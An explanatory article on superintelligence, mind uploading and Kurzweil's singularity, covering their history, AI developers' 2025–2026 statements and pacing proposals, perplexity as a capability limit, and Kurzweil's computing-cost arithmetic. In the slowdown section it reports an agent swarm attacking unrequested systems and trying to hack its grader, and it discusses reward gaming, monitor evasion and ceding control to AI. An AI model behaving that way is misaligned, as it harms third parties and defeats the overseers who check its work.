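# Superintelligence, mind uploading and Kurzweil's singularity as visions of AI replacing humanity

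## What the three visions claim and where they came from

Superintelligence, mind uploading and the singularity are three ideas about how machines might overtake or absorb humanity. In the first, engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, while people stay as they are. In the second, people become software when instruments record their brains in fine detail and a computer runs working copies. The third is associated mainly with the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with AI gradually, with the decisive stage around 2045.

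The three visions have different requirements. Superintelligence might be possible without any knowledge of the brain, since a machine might think well without resembling one. Uploading requires a great deal of neuroscience but no machine cleverer than a person. Kurzweil's merger requires powerful AI and a way to connect it to living brains. Popular accounts combine the three, partly because the same few writers developed them and partly because one can lead to another. For example, a copied brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original would already be a kind of superintelligence.

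### Machines that surpass people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association, emphasizes that an AGI can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks, whereas a narrow system for translation or game play cannot. Definitions vary, so two forecasters could expect the same events and still give different dates for AGI. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* compared several definitions and found that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, required an AGI to outperform humans, while the other definitions required only comparable performance.

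A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Wikipedia quotes as describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields that count, and had left open whether such an intellect would be conscious. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and a single brain does better at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

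Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains the first as a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can think in ways other animals cannot. The collective form is largely consistent with Bostrom's earlier exclusion of companies, because no existing firm meets his threshold. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site whose entry cites the book, the group must vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains.

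The forms have different strengths. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Bostrom held that any of the forms could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all reach the same results. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was less impressed by speed alone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called fast human-like thought "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

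### People as software

Whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal processes that cause it, at a chosen level of detail. The standard account is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its central distinction is between simulation, which matches a system's outward results, and emulation, which matches the causes of those results.

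Sandberg and Bostrom also state the distinction formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. One rule, f, turns the present state and inputs into the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a real brain would fail the strict definition, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics (three neurons are enough for chaos), and two chaotic systems that start almost alike soon drift apart. The proposed standard is therefore softer and requires only that the model's errors stay below the level of the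 brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

A program that imitates a dead relative's style from old letters is a simulation at best. A larger archive would not obviously change that, because even a lifetime of recorded experience would leave far too much about the brain undetermined. Sandberg and Bostrom put such a record at less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths (a synapse is a junction where neurons signal to each other), distributed over a matrix of 10²² possible connections.

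Emulation also differs from ordinary AI research in how much its builders would have to understand. They would need to know the brain's parts, its connections and the local rules by which each part responds. They would not need a theory of intelligence, just as a copyist can reproduce a text in a language he cannot read. This holds only if, below some level of detail, the finer workings stop mattering to how the whole brain functions. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

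Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a particular person, meant to carry on that person's mind. Sandberg and Bostrom's Oxford report defines levels of success, starting with a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts. Next comes a model that shows brain-like activity such as slow-wave sleep, then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, then one that resembles a single individual's brain more than anyone else's and keeps most of its memories and skills. The remaining levels, which would matter most to a person hoping to survive as software, require that the emulation have conscious experience and count as a continuation of the original person. Sandberg and Bostrom list these levels for completeness and then set them aside, so their roadmap is a plan for emulating brains, and the case for digital survival needs further argument.

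### From Good to Bostrom

The ideas are older than the companies that now build AI. Sandberg and Bostrom trace mind emulation back to J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined replacing brain cells with synthetic parts without interrupting consciousness. The modern discussion of superintelligence starts with the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and, in a passage that Vinge quotes, thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. People less often remember that Good expected the machine's designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought,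 and that he offered a theory of how brains hold meaning and memories.

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University brought uploading to a wide readership with *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an essay adapted from the book, describes the operation that later writers kept returning to. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models it. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec offered uploading as a remedy because he expected machines, humanity's "artificial progeny", to outstrip biological people, and he found it disappointing to live for ages while cleverer beings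 explained their discoveries in baby talk.

Vinge gave the term "singularity" its lasting meaning. In an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he proposed that superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks of computers and their users, from very close links between a computer and its user, or from improvements to human biology. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI from nothing, a view close to Kurzweil's later idea of a merger between humans and machines. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) linked that merger to trends in computing power and gave dates for it. The Oxford emulation report followed in 2008, after a specialist workshop in 2007. Bostrom's 2014 book brought much of this together and treated emulation as one of several paths to superintelligence.

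These writers read one another, which weakens any argument from their agreement. Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec, and Bostrom based the lower of his two estimates of the brain's computing power on Moravec's work on the retina. The similar decades that the three predict may therefore come from a single estimate.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

A singularity generally means a point after which technological change becomes too fast or too alien to predict. Kurzweil uses the term more specifically for the merging of humans with AI, which he expects around 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, distinguished three theses behind these uses in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave a modest and a strong version of each.

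| Thesis | Modest form | Strong form | Main advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, and one can date inventions from them with fair precision | Kurzweil |
| Limit to prediction | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds appear | Vinge |
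| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size | Good |

The strong forms of these theses contradict one another, although the modest forms support one another. Suppose someone extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099, past the arrival of AI smarter than any human. If the strong explosion thesis is right, the projection is too slow, because AI researchers that think at the speed of transistors will have taken over the work. If the strong limit to prediction is right, there is no basis for making the projection. Readers of a dated forecast of the singularity therefore need to know which thesis the forecaster holds.

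Yudkowsky assigned the theses to people more neatly than their writings support. Vinge quoted Good's explosion with approval and based his predicted dates largely on the trend in hardware, so all three theses appear in a single essay of his. The strong limit to prediction is also weaker than it sounds. The usual example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it will move, a person would have to play as well as it does. But a spectator can foresee who will win without foreseeing any of the moves.

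### What to ask of a speculative claim

A claim is speculative when it depends on at least one step that nobody has demonstrated or measured. Such a claim may still be possible, and it can stop being speculative when somebody carries out the missing step. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the idea of a "falsifiable design" from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who held that anyone proposing an unbuilt technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Four questions apply this requirement to all three visions.

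In one of his routes to superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote that large computer networks might "wake up" as a superhuman entity, but he didn't explain what would happen inside them to cause this. Moravec specified his surgeon's procedure more fully, giving each stage a purpose and a check on its success, though the surgeon's instruments were imaginary.

*Has each step worked at a smaller scale?* A sequence of plausible steps can fail at any one of them, and small trials are the easiest way to find out which. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008, most computer models were far simpler than the nervous systems they represented. The exceptions were models of small circuits, such as those that move a lobster's stomach and a lamprey's body. These models are evidence for emulation, but they are very far from a model of a human brain.

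Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rests partly on observed anatomy and partly on a multiplier he chose. He reckoned that the retina delivers a million results ten times a second and that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each, which makes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he scaled up by "a compromise factor of 10,000" and arrived at ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Bostrom counted synapses and signals instead and reached an upper figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second, ten thousand times more. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, computers would reach Bostrom's figure about twenty years after Moravec's.

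Vinge based his date partly on data and partly on judgement. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He could use a steady hardware trend to estimate when fast computers would exist, but he had to judge for himself whether anybody would by then know how to make them think. Bostrom was franker about this limit. He doubted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, had much predictive force beyond the next fifteen years, and said that longer forecasts would have to rest on what is physically feasible, with wider margins. Good expected his machine by the end of the twentieth century, but it was not built in that time. Vinge's range still has four years to run.

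## What AI developers say they are building

Good, Moravec and Vinge wrote about machines that people might build one day. Several large companies now say they are building such machines, and their public documents show whether they aim for superiority over humans. The answer depends on what superiority means. An AI could outperform people at tasks, hold enough power that they could no longer overrule it, or replace them, either at work or altogether. None of these implies the others. For example, a surgeon is better at surgery than her patients but doesn't rule them, and many officials have power over people who are more intelligent than they are.

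### From AGI to superintelligence

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and described its mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. An AI that met this definition could replace many workers. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said that the true mission is for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which calls for a nonprofit to keep control of the company, quotes that remark to argue that building AGI is legally just a means to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

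In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Ilya Sutskever used "superintelligence" for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That forecast falls short of Bostrom's threshold for a superintelligence. They also raised the possibility of existential risk and proposed an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

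The three gave two reasons for going ahead. They expected superintelligence to make the world much better, and they thought it would be very hard to stop, because it was getting cheaper to build and more groups were trying. They thought even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it. The second reason is partly self-fulfilling, since a leading company that builds quickly gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

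Sutskever later left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its founders announced that a safe superintelligence would be their only goal and product. That October, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described the "powerful AI" he expected as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman described OpenAI as above all "a superintelligence research company". He wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". He wanted developers to first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as getting AI to act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and keep it from being concentrated in any one person, company or country. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear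 and people to find new things to do. He also expected some people to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces, which is closer to Kurzweil's merger than to replacement.

Other companies adopted the word that year, adding adjectives that softened it. Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", which he contrasted with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within set limits. He favoured systems for particular fields such as medicine. A system that excelled only at medicine would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so Microsoft may be aiming for something more modest than the term implies.

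OpenAI also softened its language. In October 2025 it had aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by then AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research in tandem with human researchers. They called automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated this as a retreat. The wording was a retreat, but an automated AI researcher remained one of the company's three main goals, along with accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

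The developers aim to build AI that outperforms people, and they have said so openly since 2018. They differ over how many fields it should master and how much it should do by itself.

### The turn of late 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of two of these companies began to argue for slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" on 6 September, days after the company launched its Astra model. Mink reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki thought developers understood alignment and monitoring too poorly to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that were still voluntary.

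Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

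Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also admit such evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right."

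OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman disclosed the pause on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* separately quoted Brockman as saying that the company had suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

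In that post, Altman and Brockman mainly proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limit as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew, but they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

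This departs from Altman's 2025 plan, which would have allowed superintelligence everywhere once alignment was solved. Altman and Brockman now argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They still expected AI to surpass people. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

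### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI proposed using perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

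Pachocki made the case for this measure a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he gave the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. Pachocki argued that abilities nobody had predicted appeared along the way, even though the differences look tiny. He expected more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, but said he didn't know what they would be.

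He therefore wanted developers to agree on a first limit and on something concrete they must achieve before crossing it. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out that he gave no figure for the first limit and no date.

Microsoft supported the idea and published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this comparison works only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and divided text into tokens the same way. Pachocki had acknowledged the difficulty. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other developers would not normally have.

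The most detailed objections came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he objected that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an agent.

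Kaplan compared perplexity with an index that combines many tests of ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining scores, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

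Kaplan also expected developers to find ways to game a perplexity limit, as often happens when a measure becomes a target. Such a limit could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered dangerous because an agent trained with badly designed rewards can learn to raise its score by whatever means work. His alternatives included tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, records of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors inside the companies. Computing power would be a poor substitute for perplexity. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and many used far fewer, so a threshold set there would not have covered them.

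Pachocki had already conceded part of this, since chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The history of OpenAI's models also supports Kaplan's argument. As thezvi noted, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit based on it alone would have missed most of the progress in between. But perplexity has fallen quickly since then, and may be a better warning now than it was in 2024. Altman and Brockman proposed using it alongside other evaluations, and Kaplan's table is much weaker evidence against that proposal.

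The plan to limit AI relative to people has a different problem, because the perplexity scale has no mark for human intelligence. OpenAI published no human score, and one would not help much, because clever people are not especially good at guessing the next token of a program. Developers could use perplexity to compare successive models, but they would need other tests to find out how far any of them had moved ahead of people.

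### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published his proposals on the same day as Altman and Brockman. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that regulators could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

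Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* described the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. People would have that time to study the model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it would still use the model for safety research. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, though smaller research projects continued.

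OpenAI's limit would restrict how capable a model can be, and Anthropic's waiting period would restrict how quickly one model can help produce another, but neither proposal sets a permanent limit. A company could obey the waiting period and still build a superintelligence later. It could also pass each of OpenAI's successive limits if it satisfied whoever judged the safeguards.

### Power over people, and taking their place

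None of these documents calls for AI to rule people. Altman and Pachocki wrote that powerful systems must remain under human control, and the November post is largely a promise to keep them there. But some of those closest to the work doubt that the companies' plans would keep people in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who could see no outcome after superintelligence except permanent rule by AI. The employee said this wasn't what he preferred, but it was better than everyone dying.

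Critics call the plan to let AI take charge "handoverism". The news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and that executives elsewhere were objecting. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi is suspicious of the report because OpenAI, a competitor, often makes the same claim. He also notes that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, rejected the idea. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. That seems a fair reading. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wants people to keep control, says that developers will quickly lose it on the current course and that he doesn't know a good way to limit how fast AI progresses.

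Anonymous remarks and second-hand reports show that some people building AI expect to lose power that their employers publicly promise to keep, though such evidence can't establish what a company intends. Business Today reported that Altman and Brockman strongly disagreed with a gradual handover, and that Altman wanted companies to guard against accidental as well as deliberate transfers of control.

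The developers' documents describe AI replacing people only at work. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that could do most paid jobs better than people, and Altman expects many jobs to disappear. But he also imagines people in the 2030s loving their families and swimming in lakes, and people still having jobs a thousand years from now. Some thinkers would welcome AI as humanity's successor, but no company has adopted that as its goal.

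### The charge that the talk is marketing

Some critics do not believe the companies are close to building anything of the kind. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argued that promises of superintelligence and digital immortality have little scientific support and help to justify the wealth and power of the people who make them. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. They argued that predictions of catastrophe sell AI products almost as well as predictions of abundance, because both exaggerate what the products can do and distract from harms they already cause.

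In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai accepts that language models are useful and powerful, but argues more narrowly that the companies' alignment research mostly solves the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". If she is right, a company could sincerely want to build superintelligence and still choose its work according to what sells.

Events in 2026 gave people who doubt AI developers' motives good grounds for criticism. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders cannot verify the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company's prospectus had already listed the delay among the risks to investors. According to thezvi, Anthropic also stated there that its call for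 pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's new policy proposals as a real improvement, but pointed to its executives' role in Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for rules friendly to the AI industry.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when accused of hype, and has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. There is some independent support for this. The Tech Trenches post argues that Anthropic did move its training run, on the grounds that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Publishing perplexity figures also revealed OpenAI's progress to its competitors, which is an odd thing to do purely for publicity.

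Doubts about whether AI companies can build systems that outperform people have held up less well than doubts about their motives. AI now solves mathematical problems that had defeated experts, so the companies' aim has some substance. Their warnings can be both sincere and good for business, and outsiders will have trouble telling which motive dominates until someone independent can check the companies' commitments.

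### Calls to stop

Other critics take the companies at their word and want governments to intervene. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The signers feared economic obsolescence, loss of control and even extinction.

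A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. Casar wrote after Amodei's November essay that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

The companies still argue against stopping, though their tone has changed. OpenAI said in 2023 that stopping the development of superintelligence would be risky and perhaps impossible. Amodei still calls a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. The 2025 statement would instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince scientists and the public before continuing.

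Anthropic warns about the race to superintelligence, but the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is itself racing, that this induces others to race too, and that the safety standard it sets for them is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy means setting an example of responsible practice that competitors will copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He also admitted that the example works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

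## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing power

Kurzweil has for decades measured AI progress by price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. In the Science Friday interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he based most of his predictions on a chart of price-performance. Those predictions include human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

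### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps people make the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design better ones. He thought the effect was easiest to measure in computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the computing speed that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000.

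No single technology could have sustained this growth. Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, covers only integrated circuits, the fifth technology on Kurzweil's chart. The earlier four were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and a successor took over. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

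Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would eventually buy as many calculations per second as a human brain performs. He called this computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, because a computer also needs the right software. He thought the most promising way to get that software was to scan the brain and copy its design. He expected machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it, because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons and computers can copy what they learn directly to one another, which people can't do.

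The mathematics is short. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W,  dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which has the solution

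W(t) = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

If price-performance doubles every T years, it grows exponentially, and after t years it is P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T), where P₀ is its starting value. Kurzweil also supposed that spending on computing grows exponentially and adds to the rate at which people gain knowledge. The result is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The argument depends on its assumption about how knowledge grows. If knowledge grows only with the square root of computing power, perhaps because researchers find the easy improvements first, W increases roughly as the square of time and each doubling takes longer than the last. If knowledge grows faster than in proportion to computing power, W becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil considered the faster case and rejected it because matter and energy are finite, but he didn't work through the slower one. His equations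 fit a curve that was already on the chart, so they are not independent evidence that the curve will continue.

### Whether the doubling has kept up

In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil put the doubling time for computation per dollar at about sixteen months. He also wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation as it had in 2005. The two figures agree, since an 11,200-fold increase is about 13.5 doublings, which would take 18 years at sixteen months each.

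That is very fast, but slower than he had expected. Yearly doubling from 2005 would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold by 2023, about 23 times the gain he reported. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had risen a billionfold since he was a student and would rise another billionfold in 25 years. That would require doubling every ten months, whereas doubling every sixteen months produces a gain of about 440,000-fold over 25 years.

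The data therefore support Kurzweil's exponential but not his double exponential, which he seems to have dropped without saying so. In 2001 he stressed that his data curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In 2024 he told Science Friday that the trend was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* reports that his data run from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion in 2023, an average doubling every eighteen months.

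Other data also support the long trend in Kurzweil's chart. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used his own price series and found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012.

If the sixteen-month doubling continues, the 21 years from 2024 to 2045 contain 15.75 doublings:

2^(252/16) = 2^15.75 ≈ 55,000

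Kurzweil expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Even a millionfold gain in computation per dollar takes 20 doublings, or almost 27 years, so it would arrive in about 2051. Reaching it by 2045 would require another factor of 18 from better software or higher spending.

That requirement is modest, since growth of 15% a year would meet it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested a total of $155 billion in 2022 and have increased their investment steeply since. But spending on computers can't outgrow the economy forever, so it can bring a date forward without changing the long-run pace. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data in 2001 implies a roughly 100-million-fold gain over the same 21 years from price-performance alone.

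### How much computation a brain performs

In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to estimate the human brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 appendix he used 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, though he thought reproducing the behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. By 2024 he had lowered his main estimate to 10¹⁴. He also mentioned a trillion (10¹²) to Science Friday, but he may have meant a trillion per dollar, the unit on his chart. Nordhaus estimated about 10¹⁸.

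Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The totals differ because nobody knows which of the brain's activities a computer could leave out without affecting thought. The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount, starting from Kurzweil's half a trillion calculations per dollar in 2023 and assuming that figure doubles every sixteen months.

| Estimate (calculations per second) | Source | Year when $1,000 buys it |
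|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Kurzweil, 2024 | about 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | about 2029 |
| 10¹⁸ | Nordhaus, 2015 | about 2038 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, 2005, for every neuron and connection | about 2042 |

Kurzweil has argued that even large errors in the estimate move the date by only a few years. A tenfold error moves it by about four and a half years. But these estimates, like Moravec's and Bostrom's, differ enough to move it by about two decades.

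In 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which was a twentieth of his 2005 estimate of the brain's capacity but five times his 2024 estimate. The forecast date was therefore several years too early by the first estimate or a few years too late by the second. He may have had good reasons to lower the estimate, as artificial neural networks had by then done a great deal with modest hardware, but a forecast is hard to test when the forecaster can change its target by a factor of 100.

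Kurzweil's choice of 2045 is even looser. He wanted a date when machines would have far more computing power than all human brains combined. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he counted only the hardware produced in one year, although his argument called for all the hardware in existence, a fairly small error. It also asks why the changes he predicted for the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough to count as the singularity.

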